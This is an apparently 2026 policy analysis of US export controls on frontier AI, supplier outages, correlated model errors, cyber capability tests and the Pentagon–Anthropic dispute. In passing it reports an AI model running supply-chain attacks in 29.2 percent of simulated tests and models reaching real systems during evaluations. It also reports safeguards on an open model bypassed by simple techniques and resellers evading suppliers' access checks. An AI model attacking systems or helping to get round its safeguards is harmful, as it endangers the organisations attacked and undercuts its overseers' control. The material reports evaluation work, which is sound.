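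Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, examines the effects of this secrecy in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare. It is unclear which models the framework covers, who has a copy of it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Allies can hardly negotiate an exception to such a restriction without knowing whether it exists.

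Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test of hacking ability could help a developer train a model to pass it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping those tests classified but publishing a simpler threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Allied governments could use the same threshold to predict which models might reach them late.

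### The bills before Congress

Several bills would replace the informal system with a legal one or add to the government's powers. None had become law by early December.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
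| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after a catastrophic incident |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (discussion draft) | Require transparency, independent audits and security testing |
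| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology |

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the first three, and the kill-switch bill is in TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

A statute would help allies in some ways. The MONITOR Act would openly make approval mandatory, so foreign customers would at least know that a launch depended on it. If Congress also required published reasons and let courts review decisions, as the Center for American Progress recommends, the government would find it harder to issue an unexplained order on a Friday evening, as it did with the June letter. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

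But a clear law can also make a cutoff harder to challenge. The plaintiffs in the Fable lawsuit had a plausible argument because Congress had never clearly said that using a model from abroad is an export. The Remote Access Security Act would weaken that argument. The act would apply only to controlled technology, so BIS would still have to add a model to the control list or send its developer a letter. After that, a hospital in Lyon would need an American license to use the model, or an exemption that Washington had chosen to give its allies.

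## What happens to users when a supplier stops or fails

A hospital that drafts its discharge letters with a hosted model can lose that model in four ways. The supplier's computers, or something they rely on, can break down. A government can order the supplier to stop, as the US government did in June 2026. The supplier can go bankrupt, retire the model or change its terms. The supplier can also run short of chips because of a shortage further up the supply chain, such as in chip packaging or gallium.

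| What goes wrong | Who can fix it | How long it lasts | Does a second supplier help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | Engineers at the supplier or its cloud company | Usually hours | Yes, unless both rely on the part that broke |
| Government order | The government that gave it | 19 days in the June case | Only if the order leaves that supplier alone |
| Commercial failure or new terms | The supplier, or whoever buys it | Possibly for good, often with some notice | Usually |
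| Loss of an upstream input | The input's maker or its government | Months or years, after a delay | Little, if both need the same chips |

### Outages measured in hours

Technical outages are the most familiar of the four and usually the shortest. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Cloudflare each published an account of a large failure in 2025.

| Date | What failed | Approximate duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
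| June 10, 2025 | OpenAI's servers, after a routine software update | More than 10 hours | ChatGPT and businesses using OpenAI's models, though many requests still got through |
| June 12, 2025 | Google's cloud, after a faulty policy change | More than 7 hours to full recovery | Spotify, Discord and part of Cloudflare |
| October 20, 2025 | Amazon's cloud in Virginia, after an address-lookup fault | 15 hours | Snapchat, Signal, British banks and the AI search company Perplexity |
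| November 18, 2025 | Cloudflare, after a file grew too large | 3 hours, and nearly 6 to full recovery | ChatGPT, Claude and X |

The November failure of Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors, showed that a second AI account can fail as a backup. OpenAI and Anthropic both used Cloudflare, so many people could reach neither company's models, even though the models were still running. A hospital that used Claude through Amazon's cloud was probably unaffected.

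Dependencies between suppliers are hard to spot in advance. Cloudflare had a partial outage in June 2025 because one of its storage services depended on Google's cloud.

A service can also get worse while remaining available. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) mentions a quality problem in Claude Code that lasted from April 16 to 20, 2026. A fault like that produces no error message, so a backup plan triggered by errors would never start.

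The four outages in the table lasted about 38 hours altogether. The June order kept Fable 5 offline for roughly twelve times as long.

### What the June withdrawal did to users

Buying Fable from another seller did not protect users when Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with the export order. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers of the big cloud platforms lost Fable at the same moment, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, not the platforms. These customers also waited longer to get it back, since on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable on its own services first and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible".

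According to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco still had access to an earlier preview of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off. Two organizations in the same field could therefore keep or lose access depending on which version they had.

The withdrawal was a natural experiment because the US government chose the timing and no customer could opt out. Hua followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat weaker model, and never used Fable. Public records on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, show which model developers used because Claude Code can add the model's name to each code change it helps with.

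The developers switched within a day. While Fable was available, its name was on 82 percent of the group's Claude-labeled changes. During the suspension, its share was less than 1 percent and Opus 4.8's was 75 percent.

The developers' output barely changed. Hua's main measure is the merge rate, the share of proposed code changes that become part of a project within seven days. Access to Fable raised it by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect could easily be zero. Each developer proposed 4.8 changes a day before Fable came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterward.

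This is good evidence that programmers can lose a new model without much trouble, but it is weaker evidence about losing a supplier. Anthropic's other models stayed available in the same tool and on the same account. The developers had had Fable for three days at most, so few can have built anything that depended on it. The merge rate also had little room to change, because the group was already merging about 93 percent of its changes before Fable. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developers who submitted them had merged 95 percent themselves, so the merge rate mostly measures developers' satisfaction rather than code quality.

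A complete cutoff happened once, when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. Hua cites a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky in which the overall output of experienced Italian developers did not change. But ChatGPT was a much weaker tool then, and developers relied on it for much less of their work.

After the restoration, only 27 percent of the group's labeled changes named Fable. This drop may reflect changes to the product as well as a loss of trust. Anthropic's new safety filter blocked harmless coding requests more often, and subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable. Mehta (2026) warned in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* that subscribers would have to pay for Fable separately from July 8. Hua's figure covers July 2 to 15, so more than half of that period fell from July 8 onward.

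Rivals moved quickly to win over nervous customers. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser consider these launches responses to the order. The advertising surely was, but training a model takes much longer than a day. Hua's model shares don't measure how many developers took up such offers, because they count only work labeled as Claude's.

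Companies that had built the models into their own products seem to have had a harder time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that production systems using the models stopped mid-task, but don't say how many. A programmer can pick another model from a menu, but a hospital's letter-writing software may be set to use one particular model and return an error until somebody changes it. The hospital will also want to check a few hundred letters from the replacement before trusting it. The effects of such disruption, and of security teams losing Mythos, are still largely unmeasured.

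Contracts mostly left these costs with the customer. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), a law firm's analysis written three days after the order, draws on a Queen Mary University of London review of AI suppliers' standard terms. Many of the suppliers' terms allow them to suspend service when the law requires it. The terms often treat a government order as force majeure, an outside event that excuses the supplier from performing, but the customer usually still has to pay. Customers billed by the token owe nothing for output they never generated, so the obligation to pay mainly hurts those who committed to a minimum spend or a fixed subscription.

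### When the supplier fails or changes the deal

No leading model developer has gone bankrupt, but Woodward and Rogoyski call the developers commercially fragile because they borrow and raise far more than they earn and so depend on investors' confidence. This year's surge in revenue makes the worry less pressing for the leading developers. Woodward and Rogoyski also expect that another company would probably buy a failing developer, which would keep its models running but could change their price and slow their improvement.

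The retirement of a model is a more ordinary risk. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users objected and formed a movement called Keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) argues that people develop stable ways of working with a particular model, and that these may not transfer to a substitute that does the same job. A hospital would then have to rewrite instructions and retrain staff, even if the new model is better on paper.

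Customers usually get more time to react to a change of terms than to an export order. But Anthropic gave subscribers about a week's notice of Fable's new payment terms, less time than most hospitals need to approve a purchase.

### Two suppliers with one weakness

Suppose a hospital can use either of two AI suppliers, and each is down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each supplier's downtime has a cause that stops both, they are down at once about 0.5 percent of the time, or 44 hours a year. The second supplier then cuts the hospital's downtime by about half, rather than the 99 percent the hospital would expect if failures were independent.

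Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this. If q is the share of time each supplier is down and β is the part of that downtime with a common cause, then

P(both down) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The first term is the shared downtime, and the second is the chance that separate failures happen to overlap.

| Share of downtime with a common cause (β) | Both down, percent of the time | Hours a year |
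|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 1 percent | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| 10 percent | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| 50 percent | 0.50 | 44 |
| 100 percent | 1.00 | 88 |

If even 1 percent of the downtime is shared, both suppliers are down at the same time for twice as long as they would be if their failures were independent. If 50 percent is shared, adding a third supplier with the same weakness would reduce the time when all are down by about 13 minutes a year. The hospital would do better to replace one of its two suppliers with one that uses a different cloud or is subject to a different government.

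Nobody outside the companies can calculate β with any confidence, and it differs by type of failure. The June letter named only Anthropic's models, so a hospital that also had an OpenAI account could keep using OpenAI's models. β would be 100 percent for an order covering every American frontier model.

One failure can also cause another. Hua notes that the Fable users who switched to Opus 4.8 may have slowed it down for everyone else, and they were only one model's users moving within one company. If all of OpenAI's customers switched to Anthropic at once, Anthropic would need spare chips to serve them, and chips have been scarce all year.

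### When different models make the same mistake

Two suppliers can fail a user at the same time, even when both services are running, if their models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to each question, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

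This matters to a hospital that uses one model to check another's work. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 percent of multiple-choice questions about drug doses, and when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong dose 60 percent of the time, the rate Kim and colleagues found. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1 percent of questions and agree on the wrong dose on 0.6 percent, so the second model catches most of the first's errors. If they are always wrong on the same questions, they agree on the wrong dose on 6 percent, and the second model catches fewer than half.

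*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get more capable, even after adjusting for the fact that accurate models agree more often because they are right more often.

Some of the overlap probably comes from the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5 percent of the questions in one popular exam contain errors. Both studies also predate today's models, and neither is direct evidence about discharge letters.

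The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that banks could come to depend on the same few AI suppliers, and that widely used models could lead them to make the same trades. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how a weakness shared by widely used models could make many lenders misjudge the same risk and misprice their loans.

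EU supervisors can now oversee technology companies that are critical to finance. Their first list, from November 18, 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, or Cloudflare, and Cloudflare had an outage that same day.

### How a cheap input can stop an expensive product

Upstream, people often fear that a country such as China will raise the price of a mineral it controls. Akimitsu shows why a price rise would do little harm. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the amount of it in each unit. The input's share of the cost is then

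θ = px / C

If the price rises by Δp and nothing else changes, the product costs xΔp more to make. As a fraction of the original cost, that is

ΔC / C = xΔp / C = θ × (Δp / p)

In percentage terms, the product's cost rises by the increase in the input's price multiplied by the input's share of the cost. It rises less if the manufacturer can use less of the input.

If a $10,000 component contains $1 worth of gallium and gallium becomes ten times as expensive, the component costs $9 more, or 0.09 percent. If there is no gallium at all, nobody can make the component at any price.

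Electricity accounts for a much larger share, about 7 percent of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center, according to Epoch AI's figures. Doubling the price of power would raise the total cost by about 7 percent, a noticeable increase that the owner could probably afford.

The formula covers the cost of production, but in a shortage the selling price can rise much further because customers bid for the few units left. In 2021, carmakers halted assembly lines because they lacked chips, some of which cost only a few dollars. In September of that year, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce the industry's 2021 production by 7.7 million vehicles and its revenue by $210 billion.

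Restrictions on gallium have not yet caused anything comparable in AI. China began requiring export licenses for it in 2023, banned exports to the United States in 2024 and suspended the ban in late 2025. The price outside China rose sharply, as Akimitsu notes, but Nvidia's sales kept climbing. The ban applied only to the United States, and buyers elsewhere could still get licenses. China has thus shown that it is willing to restrict gallium, but the effect of a complete cutoff remains unknown.

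Losing TSMC's advanced packaging would be worse, though users would not notice at first because data centers would keep running on the chips they have. But new capacity would stop arriving while demand kept growing, so suppliers would have to ration access or charge more. The hospital's second supplier would also be short of these chips.

### What precautions cost

Because these inputs make up a small share of costs, they are cheap to stockpile. The world produced about 909,000 kilograms of low-purity gallium in 2025, according to Akimitsu. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, a year's output would cost $0.9 billion, about 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter. Packaging, however, is a service, so nobody can store it. A government could store finished AI chips, but they would lose much of their value within a few years.

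For a single organization, the main precaution is a switching plan. The hospital keeps an account with a second supplier, writes its software so that staff can change the model in one place, and saves a set of test letters to check the replacement. It should also send some real work to the second model all year, say 5 percent, because an untested backup may not work when it is needed. The model fees are small. The staff time needed to test every new version on two models instead of one costs more, and reserving emergency capacity costs more still.

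How much to spend on preparing for a cutoff depends on what the cutoff would cost. Suppose a day without the model costs the hospital $20,000 in overtime, and it expects a 19-day cutoff once every ten years. The expected loss is $38,000 a year. A plan that restored the letters after one day would save $36,000 of that, so a plan costing $100,000 a year would cost more than it saved. A company that runs a power grid or a payment network could justify spending far more.

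Better contract terms can shift some of the loss back to the supplier. Bristows suggests that customers ask for proper notice, prompt resumption of service, lower fees if they have to fall back to a weaker model, and the right to leave without a penalty. For interruptions caused by government orders, the legal website Terms.Law proposes a compromise in which the supplier would owe no compensation, but the lost days would count toward the customer's right to cancel and the fees would stop after a set time. Suppliers usually negotiate only over large or strategic deals, and they may charge more in return. Even when a customer gets a refund, the work that depended on the service still has to be done another way.

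A stored model keeps working as long as its owner has the chips and staff to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep lawful copies of open weights and the capacity to use them, rather than count on downloading a model in a crisis. They estimate that running such models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus a few million for each model adapted to a national language or specialist field. These preparations would protect a country against an order from Washington or a supplier's bankruptcy, but they would not help much in a long chip shortage, because the country would still need to replace its chips as they wore out.

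## The security case for sharing with allies and for holding back

A model that can find security holes in a hospital's network can help the hospital close them or help a criminal get in. Opponents of sharing such models with allies argue that it would give attackers more places to steal them from, while supporters argue that without them, allied hospitals, banks and ministries would have to defend themselves with weaker tools. The stakes of either choice depend on how capable the models are, which British and American government testers have measured.

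### What the strongest models can do

In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest network test so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes how three OpenAI models each tried, without human help, to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in, and its security controls are stronger. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

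| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | no figure | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs is a strong result, but the sample is small. A model with a 78 percent success rate would still succeed in all twelve runs about 5 percent of the time. The five hours reported in many headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

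The test leaves out much of what protects a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that nobody was watching the network and responding, and that it was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence about what a model can do inside a network than about whether it can get in from outside.

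AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has them on, and OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a model that passes a test may be able to do more than the test requires.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a second tester, Irregular, reports clearer limits on challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top tier. A perfect score on Zero Energy evidently doesn't mean that a model can break into every system.

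OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its scale. OpenAI says one way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating.

### How close the open models are

Attackers can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, just before the company was due to publish the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests.

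One test has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model on cyber tasks a month earlier. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which gives an attacker control of the target. The best models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

The other test is The Last Ones, an older and easier network with a planted route of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. AISI had used it in April to test Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to reach the end.

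| Model | When tested or released, 2026 | Average steps completed, of 32 | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 11 | no figure |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models at the time | July | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The testers called the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests on K3, and its overall cyber score comes from the Chrome tasks alone. One success in ten attempts is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

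The comparison probably overstates the difference in ability available to an attacker, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker can therefore use all of K3's ability but only part of a stronger American model's, unless someone steals that model or finds a way around its safeguards.

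### The case for holding back

Every place that stores a model's weights is another place to steal them from. If each site has a yearly theft risk p and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft among n sites is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20 sites has a 1 percent risk of theft, the probability of at least one theft is P = 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. An attacker needs only one theft, so the combined risk matters even if each host considers its own risk negligible. The true risk per site is not public, so the table gives the result for three guesses.

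| Number of sites | 0.1% risk per site | 1% risk per site | 5% risk per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 23% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |

The security of each site matters at least as much as the number of sites. If 19 sites each have a 0.1 percent risk of theft and one careless site has a 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one theft is 6.8 percent. Without the careless site, it is 1.9 percent. This supports strict entry standards more than a general refusal to share, because 19 well-guarded allied sites add less risk than one badly guarded site in the United States.

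Allies would add only part of the 18 percent risk, because American developers already run their models in several cloud companies' data centers. If a model were in 15 places and allies added five, the risk would rise from 14 to 18 percent. The formula also assumes that thefts at different sites are independent. If all the sites share one weakness, thefts tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one theft is lower than the formula gives. That is the chance that matters for security, since a thief needs only one copy. Shared weaknesses make outages worse, however, because a customer needs one working supplier and a shared weakness makes it more likely that all suppliers fail at once.

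The calculation covers sites that hold weights, which an allied bank with hosted access does not. A dishonest employee, or an intruder who takes over the bank's account, could still use the model to prepare attacks. The supplier can close the account once it notices, which limits the damage in a way that isn't possible after a theft of weights. But approved users of a restricted model often face weaker safeguards than the public does, and the supplier has to detect misuse among people whose legitimate work looks much like an attack.

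Rivals could also get a model through an ally. The physicist Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British team during the Second World War and passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. But the Americans Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also passed secrets to the Soviets, so keeping the British out would not have prevented the leaks. Similarly, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts on its own commercial service, which would not have required a leak from an allied government.

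The remaining argument for holding back is that delay gives defenders time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an Anthropic analysis, reports that the security teams that got Mythos Preview in April found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. Five months later, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was available. It had similar abilities, and simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

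Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restrictions worked and that a Chinese competitor is careless. It also counts vulnerabilities found, but a hospital is safer only once someone writes a fix and the hospital installs it. Still, 10,000 vulnerabilities is a large number, and this is the best direct evidence that a restricted release can do some good.

### How much time withholding buys

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

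AISI's estimates are a little shorter. In July, it put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest model matched Anthropic's June model on three new networks. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four or five months. Half a year is a reasonable summary of the lag, but anyone planning defenses should probably assume less.

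GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If Epoch AI's gap holds, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model around May or June 2027. An open model that can beat the Zero Energy network could arrive a month or two sooner, because GPT-6 Astra can also beat it and British testers already had that model by late September. However, AISI warned in July that past gaps don't show whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps, and the Astra models made another such jump.

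The gap also reduces the risk from theft, because someone who steals a model's weights after an equally good model is free to download gains little. If only thefts in the first six and a half months matter, the risk for 20 sites falls from 18 percent to about 10 percent. Sharing a model and holding it back both matter less as the model ages.

On June 26, Tom Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that free models had already closed the gap with the frontier. The joint test of Kimi K3 a month later found a large gap, so his claim was premature. By late September, though, Anthropic was describing GLM-5.3 as comparable to the model it had withheld in April.

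Attackers don't always have to wait for an open model. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes a recent rise in AI-assisted attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Where resellers can get around a supplier's checks, keeping the weights secret delays attackers by less than half a year.

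The delay is useful only to defenders who can use the model during it. For a hospital group that has to check its own software, the useful time is roughly

useful time = head start − wait for access − time to install fixes

If the head start is six and a half months and fixes take a month to install, a group with access from the first day has five and a half useful months, while a group that waits three months for approval has two and a half. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos in September, the same month American and Anthropic testers were publishing their assessments of GLM-5.3. By then, Europe had lost much of the head start from the April model.

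The argument from delay is that keeping a model from the public slows attackers down. Its main weakness when officials apply it to allies is that also keeping the model from, for example, a German hospital's security team slows down a defender, and helps only to the extent that the team might leak or misuse its access.

### Did defenders use the time?

Software makers issued fixes at record rates after June, and by September 22 there had been no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The NCSC's chief executive said the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month of the autumn (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

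On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The timing roughly fits the release of GLM-5.3, but the agency did not blame any one model, and it added that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. Finding new vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's partners did with 10,000 of them, does little to protect organizations that have not installed older updates.

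Publishing a fix for a software flaw can also draw attention to the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for six releases at about $1,000 each. Organizations used to treat the delay between writing a fix and installing it as routine, but it is now dangerous. An American bank with early warning can prepare for this delay, while an allied bank without any warning may first learn of the flaw when attackers do.

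Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, expects AI to favor attackers for now because defenders can't use it as freely. A hospital that lets a model rewrite its settings may shut down a ward, while an attacker loses nothing by breaking something in a victim's network. If Chismon is right, extra months help defenders less than they appear to, because much of the time goes into approvals and testing.

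### The case for sharing

Computer networks cross national borders. In June 2017, malware aimed at Ukraine spread through multinational companies' networks within hours and disrupted the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drugmaker Merck. Estimates of the worldwide damage reach $10 billion. An American port that depends on a Danish shipping company's booking system has a direct interest in that system's security. American forces in Germany and Japan likewise depend on local power and telephone networks.

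Allies get part of this protection even if only Americans have access. If an American team uses Mythos to find a security flaw in Windows or Linux, Microsoft or the Linux developers fix the flaw for everyone, and a hospital in Lyon gets the same update as one in Boston.

Allied countries also use software that may have no American customers, such as French patient-record systems, Polish tax software and Japanese rail controls. American defenders have little reason to check this software, though attackers have plenty. The argument for giving allied security teams a restricted model is therefore strongest for local software and for systems that each organization sets up differently, which no outside company can repair.

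*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes how a joint team from the NCSC and the science ministry is testing frontier models on the government's own cyber defense. The results also matter to the United States, whose agencies have similar old systems to defend.

Allied testers also find problems in American models. In September, British tests found that GPT-6 Astra attacked open-source software projects in 29.2 percent of simulations (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The model touched no real systems, and the simulated rate does not predict how often it would misbehave for customers. OpenAI and the US government would still want this information before the model's successors came out.

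American testers might have found the same behavior themselves. A second team helps only if the two teams look for different things, as AISI and Irregular did. If each team catches 60 percent of serious faults and their misses are independent, together they catch 84 percent, but if they always miss the same faults, the second team adds nothing. The argument also supports early access only for a few dozen expert testers, and has little bearing on whether a French bank should have Mythos.

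### Did customers move to Chinese models?

Advocates of sharing add that if Washington makes American AI unreliable, other countries will use Chinese AI. China is offering it. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that on July 17, a day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance" by one country. He also promised that China would work with Southeast Asian, African and Latin American countries through a new international body.

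OpenRouter's figures seem to support the claim at first. The Chinese share of usage rose from about 20 percent in mid-2025 to 48 percent at the end of June 2026 and 66 percent on July 20. The June export order came shortly before the biggest jump.

The timing weakens the claim further. Closed models still had about three-quarters of OpenRouter's usage in December 2025, so Chinese models made most of their gain up to June 30 in the following six months. The order was in force for only the last 18 days of that period. The jump to 66 percent, if it is real, came after July 1, when Fable was back, and it includes the first days of Kimi K3. A loss of trust could have outlasted the order, but cheaper and better Chinese models would explain the same numbers on their own.

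Most of the programmers who lost access to Fable switched to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue also more than tripled between January and August, so paying customers did not leave in large numbers.

This evidence doesn't cover the customers who matter most to the claim. A health ministry that signs a five-year contract switches suppliers more slowly than a programmer on OpenRouter, and its reaction to the June order may not appear in any data until 2027. OpenRouter's totals also mix American customers with allied ones. A proper test would track usage by country and compare allied customers with American ones, who also lost Fable but had less reason to fear another order aimed at foreigners. For now, the claim that the June order pushed customers toward China is plausible but unproven.

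### Are a few firms easier to guard?

Concentration could improve security at home even if it harms dependent countries. The theft formula gives this some support. If five sites held all the frontier weights instead of 20, and each site's yearly risk stayed at 1 percent, the yearly chance of a theft would drop from 18 to about 5 percent. A government with a few dozen qualified inspectors can also monitor three companies more closely than 30.

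But the risk per site would probably change. A spy agency with five targets instead of 20 will put more people onto each one, and each site will hold more worth stealing. If that raised the risk per site from 1 to about 4 percent, the advantage of having fewer sites would be gone. Larger companies can also pay for better security, which would lower the risk, but no public figures show which effect is stronger.

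Recent experience doesn't suggest that the leading companies have solved the problem. Martin's September article notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. These were testing accidents, not thefts, but four of the world's best-funded developers made the same kind of mistake within a few months. Such mistakes are easier to check for when there are few firms, but one bad practice can then affect most frontier developers.

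A government that depends on a few firms may also have trouble saying no to them. A company that supplies the military, runs part of the civil service and employs a large share of the relevant experts can ask for lighter rules or better contract terms, and officials have few alternatives if it refuses to work with them. The clearest test so far came in February 2026, when a supplier and the American military disagreed over how the military could use a model.

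### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had contracts with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. After months of negotiations, the two sides could not agree on whether the military could use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that his department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. New Kerala's *Anthropic AI Defies US War Dept Over AI Ethics* reports that Hegseth also accused the company of duplicity. President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products.

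Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement, which lets the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", according to The Next Web (2026). The contract reflects the department's view that Congress and the courts set the limits on military action and a supplier shouldn't add its own.

There is a good argument for this position. Voters can remove a president but not the board of an AI company. A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that it will work during an operation even if the supplier objects to it, just as aircraft makers don't approve each mission. A supplier that could withdraw its product over a disagreement would be a supply risk in the ordinary sense.

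Anthropic replied that it had never claimed such a power. In its statement before the designation, it accepted that the military makes military decisions. It also said it had never objected to particular operations or tried to impose limits case by case. The two excluded uses had never been in its contracts. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said it supported all other lawful national security uses. After the formal designation, it again described its exceptions as broad areas of use unrelated to running operations.

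Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exceptions. It objected to mass surveillance because AI could undermine democratic values, which is a judgment about what governments should do even when the law allows it. That judgment is more pressing now that software can read records agencies never had the staff to go through. Its other concern was that today's technology can't do some things safely and reliably. This is a claim about performance, so tests could in principle show that a weapon had become reliable enough.

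The department could have resolved its side of the dispute by switching suppliers, as it did within hours, but the supply-chain label went further. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, criticized the label for treating an American company worse than a foreign adversary. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, while Elon Musk sided with the administration.

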